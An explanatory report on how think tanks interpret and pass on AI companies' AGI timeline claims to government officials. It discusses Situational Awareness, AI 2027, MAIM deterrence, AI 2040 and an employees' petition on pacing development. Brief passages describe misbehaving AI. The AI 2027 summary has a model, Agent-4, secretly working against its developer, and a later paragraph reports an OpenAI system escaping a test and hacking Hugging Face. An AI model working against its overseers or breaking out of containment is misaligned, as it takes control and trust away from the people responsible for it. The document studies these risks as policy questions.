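# How think tanks carry AI companies' AGI timeline claims to government officials

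## What do think tanks do with company claims about when AGI will arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and companies, forecasters and governments define it a little differently. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Someone with short timelines thinks AGI is likely within about five years, or at least likely enough to plan for. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

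Some of the shortest timelines come from the people who run the companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the near future, pointed out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. If they are right, governments have less time to prepare than a legislature often needs for one large bill. But officials who believe a wrong prediction will spend money and political capital on an emergency that never comes.

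Few officials can judge for themselves when AGI will arrive, so many turn to think tanks, which study policy questions and write advice for people in government. A think tank seldom repeats a company executive's predicted date unchanged. Its analysts may use the date as a planning assumption, treat it as one estimate in a wide range, or discount it as an exaggeration.

### What company leaders have claimed

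In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". He gave no date in that sentence. TIME reported the statement along with OpenAI's turn towards superintelligence.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave the White House a forecast in March 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and in its reply of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) predicted that "powerful AI", as it calls the technology, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Elsewhere in the letter, the company stated that such technology would be built during the current administration, which runs to January 2029. Anthropic was firmer in its public summary than in the letter, writing that it expected these systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Around the same time, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,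 spoke of two years, three, "maybe four", with "70 or 80 percent confidence", in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. An official could thus have seen one company's forecast as an earliest date, an expected date and a probability before any analyst had interpreted it.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI timeline during 2026. In April he said AGI was very likely within five years, in June he estimated three to five years, and by October he estimated two or three, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

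On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

### Why the definition changes the date

Within about seven weeks of each other, Brockman said AGI had arrived and Hassabis said it was two or three years away. They could still agree on what current models can do, because they define AGI differently. OpenAI defines it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. An older OpenAI definition, quoted by TIME, requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Hassabis requires a system with all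 the cognitive capacities of the human mind. A system that did most paid work better than people might still lack one of those capacities, in which case it would be AGI under OpenAI's older definition but not under his.

Forecast dates for AGI also depend on whether the definition includes physical work, so readers need the definition to interpret the year. In its comments on the Action Plan, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, distinguished a weaker AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, from a "strong" AGI that includes robots capable of assembling a car from written instructions. It cited forecasts of 2026 at the earliest for the weaker form and 2030 for the strong one.

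Anthropic's letter has a four-part definition, which at least lets a reader see what the company is predicting. Powerful AI would:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks;
- control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

Different definitions of AGI can explain only some of the disagreement about when it will arrive. If every system that meets a strict definition also meets a looser one, the strict milestone cannot come first. So when one forecaster gives an early date for a demanding milestone and another gives a late date for a similar one, they disagree about the pace of progress. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the systems he expected would do basically any remote work. In spring 2026, the panel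 behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* considered something close to that: AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median year of 2047, assuming the milestone comes this century. That is nearly two decades later than Amodei's forecast, and better definitions will not close the gap.

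### Why officials cannot easily check

The companies hold much of the best evidence. Constantin noted that the US government's review of new models before release is voluntary and expressly excludes any power to require approval, and the European Commission can use its own evaluation powers only once a model is on the market. Anthropic had argued in its 2025 letter that the government needed the capacity to produce and weigh the evidence itself before it could decide whether to require safety tests.

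More access would help analysts judge what models can do now more than it would help them predict when AGI will arrive. Amodei said at the Council that nobody knows what a model is capable of until a million people are using it, and a timeline concerns a model that nobody has built yet. To predict a year from today's test results, an analyst needs a trend and a reason to think it will hold. Outside forecasts don't provide a neutral standard for checking company claims either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out an early arrival.

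Companies also tend to pair these dates with policy requests. In its letter, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. In a later piece on competition with China, it wrote that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be close, and that this made policy action more urgent. These requests don't prove the forecast wrong, since a company that sincerely believed it would ask for much the same things, but they do mean that an official cannot treat it as disinterested.

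The term "AGI" has also become less precise. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Reaching AGI once had contractual consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer does. He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which would be hard to audit.

### The institutes

RAND is a large nonprofit that grew out of research for the US Air Force in the 1940s and still does much of its work under government contract. But RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes its research as "independently initiated", with money from operating income and philanthropic gifts. RAND began this work in December 2023 around a single question. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* gives that question as how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI.

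The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University, but its staff do not write for academic journals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was then CSET's interim executive director, described it to 80,000 Hours as nonpartisan, evidence-driven and aimed at policymakers. CSET employs data scientists and translators. One project reviewed almost 3,000 tenders from the Chinese military to identify which universities and companies were supplying it with AI. These methods suit questions that records can help answer, unlike the question of when AGI will arrive.

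The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy, and its analysts approach AI through military competition, China and the chip supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) works on policy design, including which agency should run a programme, under what authority and with what budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards and lobbies on particular bills, so it can use a timeline more directly, as a reason for legislators to vote this year rather than in three years.

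These differences affect how think tanks use an executive's predicted date for AGI. A defence planner needs to assume something about the future before starting to plan. A congressional aide drafting a bill can often do without such an assumption, if the bill would make sense on any timeline.

### How advice reaches officials

The published report is the most visible channel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, surveys for RAND how people forecast AGI and where the methods fall short. Institutes also answer formal requests for comment, as do the companies. Just Security compared submissions on the Action Plan and found that CNAS and Google both proposed faster visas for scarce AI workers. When the finished plan appeared, Anthropic said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission.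 This overlap doesn't show who persuaded whom, but the submissions do show that companies can reach officials without going through think tanks. An official may well hear a claim from the company first and ask an institute to assess it afterwards.

Briefings are smaller and usually private. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting where two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere. They discussed what warning signs might precede more autonomous systems and what "no-regrets" steps the government could take, meaning those worth taking whether AGI arrives early, late or never. Congressional testimony covers similar topics in public, with a written statement and questions on the record.

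In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials who must respond to an invented crisis. RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners. The organisers may then publish an after-action report on what participants did and said. One of these, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), reported that participants who expected whoever builds AGI first to gain a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal processes. AGI is part of the premise in these exercises, so participants don't have to be convinced of the date.

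Institutes also draft legislative text, which busy congressional offices can adapt. Companies do this too, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on model testing in 2026. Finally, people move between think tanks and government, and an adviser who takes a government post can reach officials without an intermediary. Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House and became RAND's president in 2022.

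CSET's work on chips is one example of success. Its researchers concluded in 2019 that a few firms controlled certain chipmaking machines and design software, and that China could not soon replace them. Governments later restricted the equipment, though Toner told 80,000 Hours that they had not enforced the controls very rigorously. The researchers' argument rested on facts about a supply chain, so it would have held up under almost any AGI timeline.

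### Three ways to restate a claim

In mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI systems to improve predictably as developers use more computing power. The claim suits comparison because he addressed it to policymakers and attached a condition. An institute could restate it in three ways, illustrated here with invented wordings.

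*Agencies should prepare on the basis that AI will match leading experts in most fields by mid-2028.* This treats short timelines as a planning assumption, a statement that planners take as true for the purpose of preparing, whether or not they believe it. Both the "if" and the "likely" have gone, on purpose. Armies prepare in this way for wars they think improbable. The reasoning is that preparation pays when

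$$p \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that AGI arrives in the period, $L$ is the loss that preparation would avert and $C$ is what preparation costs. At a 10 per cent chance, a measure is worth taking if it averts a loss more than ten times its cost, so a planner can reject Amodei's "likely" and still act on his date. The trouble is that nobody knows $L$, and that $C$ runs from a few salaries to a crash programme that might alarm rival states. An assumption can also harden into a prediction once it has passed through enough briefings.

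In the uncertainty-first framing, a think tank tells officials that powerful AI may arrive by 2028, after 2040 or never by the current route. It recommends measures that make sense in every case and lists signs that would show which case is occurring. This framing keeps Amodei's "if" as a condition to monitor. Planners can set a reassessment trigger in advance, an observable event that obliges them to revise their assumptions, such as a much larger training run that yields little improvement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer this type of advice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which recommends preventing strategic disaster on the way to AGI, regardless of the course it takes. However, measures suited to every date are often modest, and a government that waits for a trigger before starting on a power station may get its electricity too late.

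The sceptical framing holds that the head of a company that sells AI has predicted, but not shown, that AI will soon transform the world, and that officials should attend to the systems already in use. It treats near-term AGI claims as unsupported or as marketing, which are separate criticisms. Siegler, a technology commentator, made the second when he wrote that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. A commercial motive is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it does not make the claim false. The criticism that the claims lack support is stronger, because a trend in general capability does not by itself establish when a machine will do Nobel-level work. Amodei partly conceded this at the Council, where he said that progress might stop within months and that people would then laugh at him for ten years, though he added that he would not bet on it.

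Real documents mix these framings. Mitre and Predd acknowledge that timelines are uncertain but accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility", because assuming the opposite could leave the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". The result works like a planning assumption without a year. One way to tell which framing a paper relies on is to push the executive's date back by ten years and see how much of the advice still holds.

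## How did think tanks receive Situational Awareness and AI 2027?

The executives gave their dates in blog posts, letters and interviews, mostly without explaining how they had reached them. Two longer documents gave analysts more of an argument to test. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team reached the same year by different reasoning, so an objection to one forecast doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

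### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, he had only asked outsiders to comment on a safety document, and the company regarded this as a leak. The New Atlantis noted in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays.

His date comes from the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Developers were increasing the computing power behind their best models by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly a tripling. Better algorithms were worth about as much again, because they let developers get the same result from less computing. Multiplying the two gives what he called effective compute, which at those rates grows over four years by

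$$10^{(0.5+0.5)\times 4} = 10^4 = 10{,}000.$$

Aschenbrenner's headline figure was ten times higher, about 100,000. Reaching it would require growth faster than the two trend rates, for instance from a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he considered plausible by the end of 2027. He wanted the larger figure because it would match the growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He found it "strikingly plausible" that with another jump of that size, plus the tools and training that turn a chatbot into an agent, models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

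In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that predicting AI could do a researcher's job required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". But those lines measure computing and efficiency. To draw a conclusion about a researcher's job from them, he relied on a comparison between AI and schoolchildren, and he admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed".

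Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that developers were running out of internet text to train on. He expected them to solve this, partly because people inside the companies were optimistic, and he quoted Amodei's guess that the shortage would not stop progress. The essay therefore relies on an executive's opinion at this step, though an official might take it for an outside check on the companies' forecasts.

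Researchers took the essay seriously enough to debate it. At the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* seminar (2024), Aschenbrenner discussed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The lab included the essay's opening paragraph in the seminar abstract.

Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), a review for the national-security law site Lawfare, rejected Aschenbrenner's date. Kannegieter accused him of four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that models can reason, that training data will not run short, and that researchers will stop models from making things up. As evidence, he wrote that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43 per cent on abstract puzzles where people average 84.

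The flat claim that language models "can't reason" looks weaker now than when it was made. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, senior editor Kevin Frazier said AI was rapidly solving the hardest mathematical problems. Kannegieter's other argument concerned how officials act when they believe a short timeline. He warned that leaders who think a struggle for survival will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, and he compared the danger to the domino theory that helped take the United States into Vietnam. He worried that governments would nationalise laboratories, shut out foreign researchers or ban large models. But he accepted that such moves might be necessary if the threat really were imminent, so this argument depended on the technical one more than it first appears to.

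RAND published an objection that depends less on when AGI arrives. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national security circles as seeing AI competition as a sprint towards a single AGI capability, to be decided within a few years. (In November 2024 a congressional commission had called for an AGI "Manhattan Project".) The paper instead recommends a "diffusion marathon", in which the United States concentrates on spreading AI through its economy and institutions. A country could build AGI first and still be slow to use it, so the advice would still have some force even if Aschenbrenner was right about 2027.

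Other RAND staff started closer to Aschenbrenner's premise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND and Perry World House, opens its summary by stating that humanity is approaching the capacity to develop AGI and that the race will probably intensify. Its papers examine how to keep that race from becoming a war, and RAND did not have to settle whether he was right before commissioning them.

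### AI 2027 and its title

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely happen next. After finishing a draft, they discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said they aimed to predict accurately, and stressed that they were not recommending the events they described.

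AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In the summary that 80,000 Hours broadcast, a model good at coding speeds up the company's research by 50 per cent in 2026. China steals its successor in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has the first AI that codes better than the best engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 top engineers working at 30 times human speed. The next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and its copies make a year's progress in a week. Then the safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of ten must decide whether to freeze it, with China two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to carry on and humanity dies out. The authors wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same start.

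AI 2027's forecast depends mostly on this feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Trend lines help estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive, but everything after that depends on how much automated coding speeds up research. If laboratories then have to wait for computing power or slow experiments, the later developments will take longer than forecast, even if the superhuman coder arrives on schedule.

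*New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat raised a similar doubt about the physical world when he interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). He accepted that a superintelligence might design a robot plumber, but guessed that the factories would take another five to ten years because somebody has to find the land and the parts. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected the process to go much faster, because governments afraid of China would remove regulatory barriers.

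The title of AI 2027 has also caused confusion. AI 2027 explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI and that its medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 per cent in 2027 and 20 per cent in 2028, with the other 45 per cent spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028 because the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent during that year. An official who planned on AGI by the end of 2027 because of this forecast would be acting on a 35 per cent chance.

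Kokotajlo's own median forecast changed several times, but AI 2027 kept its title. He told Lawfare that his median was 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 by the time they published. He also mentioned 2028 to Douthat within weeks of publication. His median reached 2030 towards the end of 2025 and was back at about 2028 by August 2026, when his group, the AI Futures Project, hoped to publish an updated forecast soon.

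About a million people visited AI 2027's website in the first few weeks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, recommended it but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Three of its authors already had ties to policy institutes. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Romeo Dean had been a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy.

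### The vice president reads it

Vice President JD Vance, the best-known reader of *AI 2027*, read it himself rather than relying on a think tank's summary. On 21 May 2025, six days after releasing its interview with Kokotajlo, the same podcast released a conversation with Vance. He told Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He said he had not listened to the Kokotajlo episode but was worried.

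Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

AI safety writers were delighted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, thought Vance was "actually thinking about it for real", and concluded that people should write their essays because someone might read them. Vance had indeed not dismissed a question about losing control of AI. But he never said he believed the 2027 date, and he didn't link any decision to the scenario in his answer. He stressed the contest with China, which takes up much of the plot and which the authors had meant as a warning.

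In July he was a guest at a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race" (Fortune, 2025), which was mainly about the administration's AI Action Plan. He could easily have held that view without reading *AI 2027*, since people in Washington already usually discussed new technology in terms of competition with China.

### Sabotage as deterrence, and RAND's answer

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027*, proposed a way to keep such a race from ending in disaster. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argues that governments should keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, stay competitive in AI, and deter one another from trying to seize superintelligence.

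*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its proposed deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that built superintelligence alone might disarm its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Because either outcome would threaten their survival, rivals would sabotage the project first, starting with covert interference in training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The prospect of sabotage would deter any state from trying. A summary of the paper in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a hypothetical in which Beijing is ahead of the American laboratories and close to an AI that could improve itself.

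MAIM doesn't depend on a predicted date for AGI, which makes it easier to present to officials who distrust forecasts. It does depend on an assumption about how fast AI will advance, because its danger point is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no people involved. The same loop drives the scenario in *AI 2027*.

RAND responded within days with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 13 March 2025). Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and he later restated and extended their objections for RAND's AGI centre in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there was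 no obvious threshold for striking.

They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. Let $V$ be what success is worth to it, $q$ the chance that rivals destroy the project, and $d$ any damage beyond the loss of the project itself. If giving up is worth nothing, the state does better to press on whenever

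$$(1-q)V > qd.$$

With no extra damage, $d$ is zero and the state presses on unless sabotage is certain.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argued, in effect, that a state still gains something by giving up. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, such as a full recursion, the state can turn to safer ones and keep much of what it wanted. Protecting a project against attack would also take money and time away from research. On feasibility, they pointed out that AI data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. The two sides were partly judging different tasks, since delaying one leading project is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry.

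Hendrycks and Khoja argued that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They are right, but mistakes are more dangerous under a doctrine that calls for governments to act on such intelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, describes how a government might miss the signs of a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary activity for one and attack without cause.

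Other critics questioned whether one state could get far enough ahead to dominate. Peter Wildeford doubted the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney noted that the United States and China were probably only months apart. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* made the related point that reaching ASI (artificial superintelligence) a week early does not by itself bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. The conservative press was more receptive. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* suggested that MAIM might deter a race or encourage countries to work together, though it had reservations about the nuclear comparison.

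Mazarr's alternative, which he named Resilient Equilibrium, starts from a slower picture. He expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps", and to reach some fields long before others. No single moment would then hand one country control over the rest, and the likelier dangers are a series of separate emergencies such as an AI-assisted pathogen or an attack on the power grid. He recommended four things:

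- a formal US and Chinese commitment not to attack each other's AI programmes, with some openness to back it up;
- better intelligence on foreign AI progress and on early signs of misuse or loss of control;
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind;
- broad resilience, from stronger cybersecurity to hiding, dispersing and defending data centres.

The two plans conflict on the last of these. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, because rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. Mazarr replies that peace in the Cold War depended on each side being unable to destroy the other's forces in a first strike. He therefore thinks that security comes from making an attack pointless, and that MAIM has the logic backwards.

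Which side is right depends heavily on how fast AI research speeds up once machines do it. Mazarr conceded that his assessment could change if "a single, profound threshold" appeared. If that speed-up took a few months, promises of restraint would be severely tested, while if it took many years, threats of sabotage would create a new danger. RAND has kept to the resilience side of the argument. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the March 2025 reply, developed that position with David Frelinger in the AGI Rideout strategy, which adds military capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried to draw the polarised camps towards strategies concrete enough to build.

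### From forecast to recommendation

In 2026 four of the five *AI 2027* authors and two new colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. They gave it a different purpose, describing it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They still used a scenario because they think many policies prove unworkable once someone has to write down, year by year, how the policies would succeed. They call this test scenario scrutiny.

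In the story, AI would reach superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it to 2040. Research and training move to new data centres, where inspectors from several countries watch the work and everything is published. Centres that only answer users' questions stay private. The openness lets each government check that the other is complying and helps companies in more countries catch up, so that no single firm or state ends up in charge.

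The authors also worried about what would happen if the deal collapsed after years of building. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, as a guess, ten times the computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times would make it ten times faster, so a broken agreement would restart the race at a much higher speed. Their remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", resembles MAIM, but both sides install it in advance. Each government gets a switch that can disable the new data centres. If the switches weren't trusted, the Americans could build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where the rival could easily seize the buildings and the owner would wreck the machines before that happened. Kokotajlo argued that this approach would be less likely than missiles to start a world war.

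Most of this advice would still apply if the default date changed. Kokotajlo considered 2030 rather late, but it was the median estimate of Larsen, who led the project. The group wanted its scenarios to cover different years, and said it actually expected 1 to 10 years. Unlike *AI 2027*, the new document has no date in its argument that a reader could mistake for the recommendation.

Frazier admired the method and promised to assign the document to his law students at the University of Texas. He was more cautious about the delay, and asked why anyone would hold back a technology that was solving so many problems. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, had called the build-up of computing power "dry tinder" for a sudden acceleration, which the kill switches are meant to contain. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, criticized the framing. He argued that the group was reinforcing a harmful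 story by writing so much about a race with China, when it could have denied that anyone wins a race to build something they cannot control. Kokotajlo answered that they had tried to start from Washington's existing views, but thought Ngo might be right. Vance's reply to Douthat is at least some evidence for Ngo's view.

Kokotajlo himself regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thought serious American regulation would probably have to come first and would make the deal easier to get. He was encouraged when about 1,000 AI company employees petitioned for governments to have the power to slow development, and when OpenAI and Anthropic, as he put it, more or less endorsed the idea. After an OpenAI system broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance that governments would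 follow Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent. He lowered his estimate for racing ahead as fast as possible from 30 to 20 per cent.

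## What does it mean to plan as if AGI may come soon?

The petition that encouraged Kokotajlo was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies. Nine days after its release, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the letter for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) and found its claims credible enough to prepare for. Other institutes have urged officials to prepare without deciding whether the companies are right. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), RAND's Chorev and Predd told officials to plan for the worst case, which officials can do even if they think it unlikely. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumed that AGI exists or is about to, in order to examine how the United States and China would behave.

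New evidence affects these positions differently. If AI progress stalled for two years, IFP would have to revise its judgment of the companies' claims. Chorev and Predd could keep their plans but give them less attention. Stokes's analysis would still apply whenever AGI arrived, because he gave no date.

### The employees' letter and IFP's reply

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by AI company employees, says the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The employees could not predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Governments and companies might then need more time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The employees asked the US government to support an international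 effort to develop those tools. They gave no date and did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune's report, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), described the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Senior people at AI companies signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

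Fist and colleagues divided the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to "pace" development is a good response. The first is stronger than what the employees wrote, because "believe they could be close" became "are close" and "automating" became "fully automating". The report also says leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic estimate full automation by 2028. Its footnote cites Altman's stated goal of March 2028 and Amodei's statement in January 2026 that the point "may be only 1–2 years away".

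To test the automation claim, the IFP team split AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. On engineering, they cited data that the evaluator METR published in January 2026, and wrote that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every seven months. There was less evidence on taste. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. In a simple METR forecast, AI would do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

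Nobody had yet shown that this was speeding up AI progress in general. In Anthropic's tests, its recent Mythos models were above the earlier trend, but the research group Epoch AI found no acceleration in its own benchmarks as of August. If computing power ran short or discoveries became harder to make, even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Several of the strongest results came from Anthropic, one of the companies making the claim. Fist and colleagues acknowledged that officials need more evidence than open letters and companies' private studies.

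They concluded that empirical evidence supported the automation claim and that they could not rule out the other two. That is a modest basis for 23 recommendations, and they gave two further reasons for acting. First, the possible harms were serious, including AI-assisted biological attacks and models that escape their developers' control. Second, if AI caused serious disruption before the government had a plan, public anger might lead to crude laws such as a broad ban on new data centres. An official can accept this second argument without believing in AGI.

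IFP also gave "pacing" a narrower meaning. The government would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Progress under this kind of pacing might still be much faster than it is today.

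The 23 measures had to address only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. They also had to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. The Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It also proposed stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens, tighter chip controls, more electricity and talks with China. A new consortium would develop verification technology, which lets each rival check how the other is using its data centres.

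If AGI came in 2045, some of these measures would keep their value better than others, so "low-regret," the term in the report's subtitle, describes them more accurately than "no-regrets" would. A pathogen early-warning system costing $80 million a year would still catch natural outbreaks. Verification technology would lose most of its purpose, although companies might use it to enforce agreements on security. Chip controls are the hardest to defend on IFP's own test, because the team wanted a longer American lead partly to gain time for managing automated research, and that time would be worth much less if automation were decades away.

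### Preparing for the worst case

In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Chorev and Predd argued from recent history. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions across the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take.

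According to the article, AI could be even more disruptive, and nobody can know its exact course. Chorev and Predd therefore argued that leaders, whether "bullish or bearish" about AI, should be ready to adapt their plans to events that could come this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They advised Washington to prepare for difficult trade-offs and to find practical steps it could take now to reduce risks and make the country more competitive.

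Their examples show how much harm surprises can do, but all three surprises actually happened. Governments also prepare for crises that never come, and an official can't use a list of past shocks to decide how much to spend on AGI instead of on the next pandemic. Predd singles out AGI because of the size of its effects. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he advised leaders to assume that AGI will be transformational if it arrives. In the inequality $p \times L > C$, he was asking officials to accept a large $L$ while leaving $p$ open.

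If AGI came late, saying "this decade" would look like a mistake, but the plans would have used little more than the time of the people who wrote and rehearsed them. It would be a more serious mistake to act on a worst-case plan before there was evidence that the worst case was happening.

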